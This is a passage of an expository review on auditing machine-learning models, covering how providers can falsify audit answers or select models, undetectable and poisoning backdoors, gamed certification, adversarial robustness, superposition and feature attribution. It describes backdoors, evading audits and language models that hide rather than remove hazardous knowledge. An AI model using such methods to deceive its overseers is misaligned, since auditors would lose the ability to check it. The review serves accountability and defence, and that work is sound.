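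A model can have high capacity and still be transparent. The paper's plainest example is a lookup table, which stores a decision for some people and refuses everyone else. Anyone could read it, but if it can store decisions for 500 people out of 1,000, then even after the best choice of 300 queries, the gap could still be anywhere in an interval about 1 wide. Opaque models can also be easy to audit. When Godinot and colleagues tuned each type of model to predict well on new cases, its manipulability on the COMPAS and income data was close to zero, even for boosted collections of at least a hundred trees, which nobody could follow by reading.

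If the auditor does not know what kind of model the lender uses, however, she has to allow for every possible model, and the theorem's worst case of 1.8 applies even if the lender is running a list of three rules. A lender that used a readable model but kept its form secret would therefore be no easier to audit. Declaring a simple class of models could make the lender much easier to audit, but the auditor would need some way to check that its later models belonged to that class.

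Godinot and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a dishonest provider would lose by choosing the class of models that is hardest to audit. In most cases, the best model in that class was less than one percentage point less accurate than the best model overall, and they conclude that providers can escape robust auditing with little loss of accuracy. But the comparison uses the best model in each class, so it leaves out the accuracy a lender would lose by moving from that model to an extreme one in the same class. For example, a lender that approved almost everyone in one group and almost no one in the other would make many bad loans.

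### How few answers decide a result

Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor's answers come from the real model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* drops that assumption and asks how many false answers could turn a failed audit into a passed one. If the true gap in the audited sample is d, the limit is ε and the smaller group in the sample has n people, the number is at least

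(d − ε) × n, rounded up.

With 500 people in each group, a true gap of 0.12 and a limit of 0.05, the proposition gives a lower bound of 0.07 × 500 = 35 changed answers. Because the groups are the same size, 35 is also enough, since each changed answer can move the gap by 1/500. Changing 3.5 per cent of the answers can therefore turn a clear fail into a pass. Even fewer changes may be needed when the sample is smaller and the gap is only slightly over the limit. In an audit of 400 people split equally between the groups, two changed answers are enough to hide one percentage point.

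The auditor can plant check queries, applications whose correct answers she already knows, perhaps because she sent them through the lender's public website as an ordinary customer. If m of n answers are false and she plants k checks, each with a probability q of looking like any other query, the probability that she catches at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ.

With 35 false answers in 1,000, 20 checks and q at 0.8, the auditor has about a 43 per cent chance of detecting the deception.

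The paper's remedy is to keep the lender from knowing which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the lender first agree on a candidate list much longer than the audit needs. The lender records its decision for everyone on the list and commits to the results. The auditor then draws her sample from these results using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. To cheat, the lender would have to falsify answers throughout the list and hope that the random sample passed the audit.

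In simulations where a provider tried to hide half its gap, this roughly doubled the calculated probability of detection. With 50 check queries, the probability rose from 68 to 90 per cent for racial disparities in the COMPAS data, and from 20 to 36 per cent for gender disparities in a set of credit-card records. For a hate-speech dataset in which one group made up only 8 per cent of the cases, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent, which is still too low to be useful.

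The doubling depends heavily on how cautious the cheating lender is. The paper's main theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass with high probability, but a smaller number might also be enough. If the list in the example contained all 10,000 people, a lender willing to accept about an even chance of passing would have to falsify about 350 answers, the same 3.5 per cent as before. Hiding the sample therefore adds the most protection against a lender that cannot risk failing the audit through an unlucky draw.

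The computing requirements are modest. Retrieving an entry takes about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gibibyte one, excluding preparation. The institutional requirements are harder to meet. A regulator must have the power to impose the procedure, the list must represent the lender's real applicants, and the auditor must have check answers that the lender cannot recognise.

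More access is another way to catch false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to audit some 3,000 small classifiers. They varied each auditor's number of queries, its computing power (the size of its own network) and its access to the classifier. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the parity gap, but access to the classifier's internal layers was decisive for telling whether a reported answer was really its response to the query. The classifiers were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a bank's model. But the pattern fits the proofs and suggests that Casper and colleagues' case for more than black-box access is strongest where the auditor has reason to doubt the answers.

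### Choosing among equally accurate models

A lender might answer every query truthfully, keep its model unchanged and still have picked that model because it refuses a particular applicant. Rudin sees a large Rashomon set, meaning many equally accurate models, as good news because it probably includes a readable one. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how a self-interested provider could exploit the same freedom of choice. They count a model as part of the set if its error on held-out data is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best model, where ε is the tolerance.

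Some researchers distinguish hard manipulation, in which someone edits a model's internal numbers after training, from soft manipulation, in which someone trains many models by ordinary methods and keeps the one that gives the desired result.

They prove that if a model is flexible enough to treat every person in the evaluation data separately, someone can change any one person's score to any value the model can output without affecting anyone else's, except for people the model cannot distinguish from her. This flexibility roughly requires as many adjustable numbers as there are people. Measures of accuracy average over everybody, so a single change barely affects them. They also prove the converse, that if the model lacks this flexibility, there is at least one person whose score nobody can change on its own.

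Chou and colleagues tested both practices on the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets: applicants for home-equity credit, census records of income, and borrowers at a German bank. Editing allowed them to reverse the decision on all but one person in the evaluation data while keeping the model's error within 1 per cent of the best. Selection had less effect, though the effect was still large on the smaller datasets. The table gives the share of people for whom at least one model in the set reversed the decision.

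| Dataset | Error within 1% of the best | Same, with extra checks | Error within 5% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Census income | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The extra checks required each model to do well on several other measures, including the ratio of approval rates between groups. They reduced the problem but did not remove it. The German figures come from only 200 test cases. The number of people a lender could affect in practice would depend on how many models it was willing to train.

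Chou and colleagues then set out what an auditor could detect at each level of disclosure.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also black-box tests | Passes | Passes |
| Also training data and code | Detected | Passes |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor who has the lender's code and data can detect an edited model by rerunning the training and getting a different result. Rerunning can't show whether the lender selected the model from several it trained, because it reproduces exactly the model the lender disclosed. The auditor has no record of the other models the lender tried. Pre-registration makes the lender state, before it trains anything, which models it will try and how it will choose among them, so the auditor can check whether the final model follows from the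 plan. Drug regulators already ask for this in clinical trials.

The table assumes that providers may describe their work vaguely but won't forge documents, for fear of the penalties. Pre-registration works only if the plan leaves little room for choice and the lender has not already run the search in private. For example, a plan to "choose a suitable model of comparable accuracy" would permit almost everything that pre-registration is meant to prevent.

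Using a readable model does not prevent a lender from choosing a model to get a particular decision. If a lender picked one scorecard from hundreds because it turned down a certain applicant, it would look like any other scorecard, and its points would be the ones actually used to score applicants. Chou and colleagues searched more flexible types of model, so nobody knows how many decisions a lender could reverse using scorecards alone.

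Chou and colleagues also examined 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from credit scoring to forensic DNA analysis. Every field required some documentation, and in most of them a regulator or court could ask for tests, data or code. None required pre-registration. Chou and colleagues consider pre-registration cheap and simple for an expert's one-off analysis in a lawsuit. A lender that keeps updating its model cannot plan so far ahead, so they recommend that it keep dated versions. A refused applicant could then challenge the version used in her case, and the lender could not defend itself with a newer one.

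### Faults that inspection cannot find

White-box access also has a proven limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in some models that no feasible test will detect. The backdoor is a hidden way to control the model's outputs, and in certain cases it is undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and training data.

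The result depends on how much of the training the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the secret rule that sets it off. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn that rule the same way, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to install. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The finding helps a lender whose data an outsider has tampered with, provided that someone can collect typical examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. It helps less when an auditor suspects the lender itself, because a developer who runs the training can change more than the labels.

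Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y without finding out which inputs it gets wrong, a user can pick a random number u, compute x + u and y − u with the program, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each attempt uses three calculations, so it fails at most 45 per cent of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost always right.

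The method replaces one query to a model about a suspicious case with several queries about random but related cases, where the model is probably behaving normally. It then computes the answer to the original query from the model's responses. It needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the model that the user cannot verify, but it does assume that the correct answers lie close to a function with a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for linear functions, polynomials, and a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

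The guarantee is somewhat limited for accountability because it is strongest where a lender least needs an opaque model. If repayment were close to a linear function of income and debt, a lender could use a readable linear formula and lose little accuracy. For images or language, where readable models are scarce, nobody has shown that the correct answers have the required structure.

### Certifying a model without reading it

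The 1.8 in the capacity theorem arises because the lender may change its model. If the lender cannot change it, the version space shrinks to one model, and the auditor's ordinary margin of about 6 points applies again. A cryptographic commitment comes close to preventing such changes. The lender publishes a short code computed from its model. The code reveals nothing about the model, and the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches it. The commitment is not evidence that the model is accurate or fair.

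To establish that, the lender can add a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an insurer that wants to keep its claims model secret. The insurer commits to the model and proves to an auditor that it reaches, say, 95 per cent accuracy on a test set. Later, with each decision, it proves to the customer that the committed model produced that result from her data. In the Vienna case, a proof of this kind could have shown that the customer's score came from the company's standard formula without disclosing the formula. She would still not have learned why the score was low or whether the data about her were right.

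A proof of training certifies that a model is the result of running a stated procedure on a particular set of committed data. It would show whether someone had edited the model afterwards, but not whether the lender had selected it from many or whether the data had been manipulated.

Luck and colleagues showed that a certificate covers only the data in the audit. Without breaking the cryptography, a provider that knew the test set in advance could obtain a valid certificate for over 99 per cent accuracy on a model that scored below 30 per cent on new cases from the same population. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly open to this problem. They propose using test data that are independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means that the provider must commit to its model before seeing the test cases. They prove that a pass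 then holds for the whole population, up to a small error. An auditor who reuses a public benchmark, or last year's test set, loses this guarantee.

All these methods need the lender's active cooperation. A regulator would probably have to require them, since a lender with something to hide has no reason to volunteer. Zero-knowledge proofs can also take a lot of computing.

### What the worst case leaves out

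A worst-case proof covers the strongest opponent its assumptions allow. It doesn't estimate how many lenders behave like that opponent, or how far an ordinary lender's model drifts when the lender isn't trying to deceive anyone. The experiments suggest that the usual drift is much smaller than the worst case. Models that Godinot and colleagues tuned only to predict well left almost no room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regressions and neural networks that still agreed with an audit. The gaps they found were consistently smaller than their bounds, which allow the company to use any model.

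There is little evidence about what providers do in practice. Chou and colleagues say it may be impossible to tell how often anyone exploits the choice between equally accurate models, though they think the incentive is clear. The paper on oblivious audits cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library, then deleted the advertisements those searches would find. If the report is right, at least one large company has adjusted what regulators see, but one case cannot show how common the practice is among lenders, whose regulators have different powers.

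An auditor who suspects drift rather than deceit can also repeat the audit, which is simpler than using cryptography. The capacity theorem limits only how long the results of a single audit stay valid. A new random sample of 1,000 people, drawn after the lender has changed its model, would measure the new model as accurately as the first sample measured the old one, as long as the answers are genuine.

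## Experiments on whether robust models are easier to interpret

The proofs about audits mostly concern a lender that changes its model or its answers. An outside attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters inputs to find cases it gets wrong. If training a model to resist such attacks also made it easier to interpret, a regulator could require robustness and get some interpretability as well. Most experiments on this question use image classifiers, because a tiny change to every pixel is easy to define and hard for a person to see.

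### Why small changes add up

Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, so no single pixel matters much. An attacker shifts every value by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together raise it by 1. That may be enough to reverse the decision, although the picture looks the same.

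Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. In general, if each input can move by at most ε, the attacker can change the score of a linear model by up to

ε × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input, but close to any particular input it behaves roughly like a linear formula. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use the standard approximation

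f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ,

where x is the input, δ is the change to it and ∇f(x) is the input gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each input changes. Dividing the model's margin (its lead over the nearest other answer) by the size of this gradient gives an estimate of the smallest change that could reverse the decision. In the example, the absolute weights add up to 100, so a picture that scores 0.5 above the cut-off needs a shift of only 0.005 per pixel. For a network the estimate can be wrong, because the gradient itself changes as the input moves.

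The input gradient is also commonly used to explain a model's output. A saliency map displays it as an image in which the brightest pixels affect the output most. Auditors can use this gradient to find where a model is sensitive, and attackers can use it to exploit that sensitivity. Any training method that shrinks the gradient therefore changes both the map and the damage an attacker can do, so the link between robustness and saliency maps is partly mathematical.

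A gradient is still a poor explanation for a borrower who was refused credit. In a linear credit-scoring formula, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every applicant. It would show her how the score changes with debt, but not how much her own debt lowered her score.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst permitted version of each example. Researchers write this as a minimax problem:

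minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where θ is the network's weights, y is the correct answer and L measures the error. The training program alternates between two steps. It holds the weights fixed and searches for the change that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed example. The search makes training much more expensive.

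In work from 2018 and 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained image classifiers lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures, but that their saliency maps matched features people can see. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) recounts these findings. Saliency maps of ordinary networks tend to look like noise. The cleaner maps were a surprise because the adversarial training formula has no term for interpretability.

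Christian Etmann and colleagues offered an explanation for linear classifiers in 2019. If such a classifier has weights w and no constant term, the distance from a picture x to the point where the decision changes is

|w · x| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow. For pictures of a given length, this distance is greatest when x and w point in similar directions. The gradient of a linear classifier is w, so the pictures that are hardest to push over the line are the ones its saliency map most resembles.

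Also in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network mistook them for a chosen wrong class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. To a person, the training set would look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. Yet the new network classified unaltered pictures correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the label but that people don't recognise, which makes a model that relies on them harder to interpret.

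Such patterns matter for accountability because they may make a network more accurate, yet a faithful explanation of a decision based on them would cite something that no applicant, judge or doctor could assess. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that tiny changes can reverse, which would explain both the lost accuracy and the cleaner maps.

### Why the maps become sparse

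Saliency maps of adversarially trained networks are also sparse, meaning that most of their values are close to zero. We can see why this might happen by comparing the linear model with one that has a weight of 1 on a single pixel and 0 on the rest.

| | 10,000 weights of size 0.01 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 100 | 1 |
| Most an attacker can move the score by shifting inputs 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

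Weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of squared weights, does not favour either of these models. Adversarial training in effect penalises the sum of absolute weights, so it strongly favours the second model, provided that model is accurate enough.

Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow, and the attacker's allowance and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as the data allow. If several classifiers are equally accurate, they approach one with the lowest sum of average gradient size and complexity. When the attacker's allowance applies to each input feature separately, gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which encourages sparsity.

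They also measured the effect in deeper networks, training one type of network on small images and using pretrained networks for a large image collection. Allowing larger attacks during training made the gradients sparser. Even a small allowance made them clearly sparser while keeping accuracy about the same as under ordinary training. Neither more weight decay nor training against attacks with a limit on the sum of squared changes made the maps sparser, as expected from the table.

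The theorem covers only binary classification and a close variant of adversarial training, so it does not strictly apply to the deeper networks. But it correctly predicted which kinds of training would make the maps sparse, which is fairly good evidence for the mechanism.

Sparse maps are easier to look at, but they can still highlight the wrong things. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a robust network may rely on the background of a picture, and its map can remain perfectly stable while highlighting that background. A lender's model could likewise depend on a reliable, hard-to-alter input that it should not use, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Adversarial training does not penalize this. An auditor might spot the postcode more easily on a sparse map than on a noisy one, but this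 benefit is limited.

### Whether readable designs are harder to fool

If robust models tend to be somewhat easier to interpret, models designed to be interpretable might also be harder to fool. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested this on models that predict the emotions music expresses. Their data included 360 film soundtrack excerpts that experts had rated for eight qualities, including fear, tenderness and tension.

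The readable design was a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates a few concepts that people understand and then computes its answer from those alone. This model estimated seven, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and combined them in a weighted sum. Hoedt and colleagues compared it with two black boxes. One predicted emotions directly from the sound. The other had the same narrow layer as the readable model, but they did not train that layer to represent the seven concepts. They also trained a robust version of each black box and repeated every training run ten times.

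On unaltered music, every model had an average error between 0.10 and 0.11. Under attack, the black boxes got much worse, while the readable model performed about as well as the adversarially trained ones. The difference between the readable model and each black box was statistically significant (t = 13.04 and 12.10). The second black box had the same structure as the readable model, so the narrow layer cannot explain the result.

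Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model and one task. The readable model also learned its concepts from a separate collection of 5,000 excerpts, while the black boxes trained only on the soundtracks, so the readable model might have been more robust simply because it had seen more music. The t values are also inflated, because the comparison seems to count each of the roughly 36 test excerpts once for every training run, as if these were independent observations.

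The readable model was also somewhat less accurate. Its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the black boxes. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by about the same amount, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. Rudin's examples of readable models that match black boxes come mainly from tabular data, and these results are some evidence that sound is different.

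In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) found in a small study of 15 bird species that concept-based models can be attacked through their layer of human-readable concepts. A person reviewing a decision would therefore need to compare the concepts with the original input, because the concepts and the answer could be consistent with each other and both be wrong.

The music study supports a claim about one way of building networks. It provides little evidence about scorecards, whose robustness depends more on where the inputs come from. An applicant cannot slightly change her debt figure if the lender gets it from a credit bureau, but she can easily fool even the simplest scorecard if she enters her own income.

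### Too many concepts for the space

Researchers have also looked inside networks for a common cause of vulnerability and opacity. Their main candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each dimension is roughly the activity of one neuron, and each concept is a direction across many neurons. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A network representing three concepts in two dimensions could place their directions 120 degrees apart, but then fully activating one concept changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5.

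In larger networks the overlaps can be much smaller, and they do little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. The network reads concept j as

its own activation + sum over the other concepts of (activation × overlap with j).

Suppose concept j overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. An ordinary picture that fully activates three of them shifts the reading of j by 0.15. An attacker who activates all 200 at a strength of 0.1 shifts it by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1. Small effects add up across concepts here, as they did across pixels in the earlier sum over 10,000 pixels.

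If the hypothesis is right, the same crowding would also make a network hard to interpret, because each neuron would help represent many unrelated concepts. The conditions for crowding are common. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that one standard image classifier distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions.

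Researchers built small networks with a narrow layer that forced superposition, then used the resulting overlaps to predict which change to an input should do the most damage. They compared the predicted changes with those found by a standard attack, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores ranged from 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is not very surprising, because the networks were linear, the predicted change was a gradient, and the attack follows gradients.

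Their result on transfer between models is more informative. Attacks designed for one model worked on another 98 per cent of the time when their concepts were arranged similarly, but only 5 per cent of the time when the arrangements differed. Superposition can therefore explain why an attack on one network often works on a separately trained one. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in attacks on larger image networks.

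Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability or the reverse. In toy networks that represented 100 concepts with 20 units, they varied how often the concepts occurred, since rare concepts encourage superposition. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and the average overlap between concepts was about half that in ordinary networks.

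No one can directly count the concepts in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the first one's activity from a small number of separate concepts. The autoencoder rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that they contain less superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether changing it there affects robustness.

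Superposition cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability. The linear model with 10,000 inputs computes a single score, so it has no superposition, but it is still easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Neurons that are less mixed than they looked

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis had done their work, disputed much of the evidence for superposition. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which both share. He blames the confusing neurons in the network's later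 layers on its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the network's size or training data, he found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

He also examined language models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90 per cent of cases have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some readers compared this with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023, a figure that came from a different model, GPT-2 XL. When he returned to GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after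 all*. If the sample is typical, about 92,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons still lack one.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, although the topics seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

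This could be a substantial improvement for an auditor with white-box access. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that imitates the first, so Rudin's objection that imitations misdescribe some of what they imitate applies to it. An auditor who can read the neurons directly avoids that error. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, likewise calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

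Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of a model, since a neuron with a harmless meaning might do something harmful in combination with another. The second objection is more serious for accountability, because an auditor might explain nearly everything a model does in ordinary use and still miss the combination an attacker finds.

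The neuron results are weaker evidence against the superposition account of vulnerability than they seem. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways neurons could be mixed without superposition. Unmixed neurons may also pass their results through a space too small to keep them separate. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even a perfect list of a model's concepts would not solve this problem, because parts that never interact on ordinary data can still be strongly connected.

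An attack can also work through many very weak effects, which a neuron's main meaning may not account for. It would be useful to test whether networks whose neurons are easier to interpret are also harder to fool than other networks of the same size and accuracy. If they are not, interpretable neurons could make ordinary decisions easier to explain without making attacks much harder.

### When disclosure helps the attacker

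A provider has some reason to worry about publishing explanations, since a saliency map and an attack use the same gradient. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives an early example, using a method for visualising what an image network has learned. The visualisations showed that one network recognised woks partly by the noodles in them. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled the network 45 per cent of the time, and some other attacks people designed from the visualisations worked up to 93 per cent of the time.

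The same discovery is useful to an auditor, who would want to know that the network relied on noodles. Keeping it secret would have left the fault in place for others to find. Secrecy also offers less protection if attacks transfer, because an outsider could train a similar model on similar data and look for weaknesses there. The 98 per cent success rate comes from small artificial networks with nearly matching concepts, so it is not an estimate for commercial systems, but it shows that hiding the weights may not be enough.

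The harm from disclosure depends on who receives the information and whether they can change the inputs. A bank takes little risk by publishing the scorecard points for debts it checks against independent records, and it may even benefit if applicants learn to repay their debts. A company that checks identity photographs takes more risk by publishing detailed saliency maps, because an impostor controls the photograph.

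Neither company can use this as a reason to turn an auditor away. A provider that fears attacks could show its weights and gradients to an authority or court without publishing them, as the Court of Justice's ruling in the Vienna case already requires for trade secrets. The danger of publication is an argument for confidentiality rules, but it doesn't support exempting a provider from all scrutiny.

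### What a passed audit leaves open

The music experiment is a small example of how an audit certificate can mislead. An auditor who tested the models only on ordinary recordings would have found almost identical errors and given them all the same result, even though an attack showed that some were much easier to fool.

A larger sample does not solve this. Suppose a model mishandles one application in 10,000. An auditor who draws 1,000 applications at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If she sees none, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on applications like these is below about 0.3 per cent. That bound holds for applications drawn at random, but an attacker chooses which ones to submit.

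The certificates that Luck and colleagues propose have the same limit, since they do not cover an input constructed to fall outside the tested population. Gorton and Lewis similarly describe ordinary training as keeping interference between concepts low on average without limiting it in the worst case.

An auditor can test the worst case by attacking the model herself, which is much easier with white-box access because she can compute the gradients. She then has to report the attack along with the model's accuracy under it. For example, Lunk and colleagues tested their networks against a 20-step search that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3 per cent. Accuracy under that attack is an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest attack of the same size, because a better search might find failures that this one missed. It doesn't measure how the model handles larger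 or different kinds of changes.

Even this kind of statement is difficult to make about language models. An attacker can rewrite the whole input, so a 3 per cent change to each pixel has no obvious equivalent, and success rates from image or music classifiers do not show how often a deployed chatbot will fail. Tests of a language model's answers can also miss knowledge the model still contains. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Such a model could pass a test based on ordinary questions, and its provider might sincerely believe the result, until someone drew out the information by asking differently.

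## Laboratory tests of whether explanations can be relied on

Adversarial training makes saliency maps tidier, but a tidy map can still be wrong about what drove the model's output. So can any other post-hoc explanation that a lender or hospital gives for a model nobody can interpret directly. Researchers can test explanations in the laboratory by altering a model and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. But they first have to decide what a correct explanation would be, and there is more than one accepted answer for one of the most popular kinds of feature attribution.

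### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing a joint cost or gain among people who cooperate. Applied to a model, the inputs take the place of the people, and the amount to divide is the difference between one person's score and the average score. The method adds the inputs one at a time and notes how far each moves the expected score. It then averages over every order in which they could arrive:

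credit for input i = average over all orders of [ v(earlier inputs and i) − v(earlier inputs) ],

where v(S) is the score to expect when only the inputs in S are known.

Defining v is difficult because a model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so someone has to choose values for them. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters, using a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first. In the data, the second input always equals the first, and both values are equally common, so the average output is 0.5. A person with inputs (1, 1) gets an output of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this difference has to be divided between the two inputs.

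The marginal definition fills in a missing input with values drawn from the whole population, while the conditional definition uses only values from people who match the person on the known inputs.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to input 1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
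| **Credit to input 2** | **0** | **0.25** |

Under the conditional definition, knowing input 2 reveals input 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1 even though the model never uses input 2. Input 2 is credited with 0.5 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, for an average of 0.25.

Suppose input 1 is a type of postcode, input 2 is race, and an output of 1 means approval. A lender could publish the marginal explanation, in which race has no effect, while a critic published the conditional one, in which race gets half the credit. Both calculations would be correct. The lender's explanation would omit that the model approves everyone in one racial group and nobody in the other, a demographic parity gap of 100 percentage points. The critic's explanation would be the same for a model that used race and ignored the postcode, so it cannot show whether the lender used race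 at all. An auditor with black-box access could find out by submitting an application with a 1 for postcode and a 0 for race.

Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal definition because they want to know what the algorithm does with its inputs, regardless of how those inputs are related in the outside world. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) treats the marginal and conditional definitions as answers to different questions, the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies, and that correlated inputs cause the same trouble for many other explanation methods. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a refused applicant much, because she can't tell from a list of Shapley values which question the lender chose to answer.

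Shapley values owe much of their authority to a theorem that no other method satisfies a certain set of reasonable-sounding conditions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, the function that assigns a value to each set of inputs, and that researchers' different choices have produced very different results. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but one choice of v, the conditional method, still gave credit to ignored inputs. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten inputs got identical credit, because no two patients now had exactly the same value for any input, so any single value was enough to identify the patient and predict the model's output.

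### Scrambling the model

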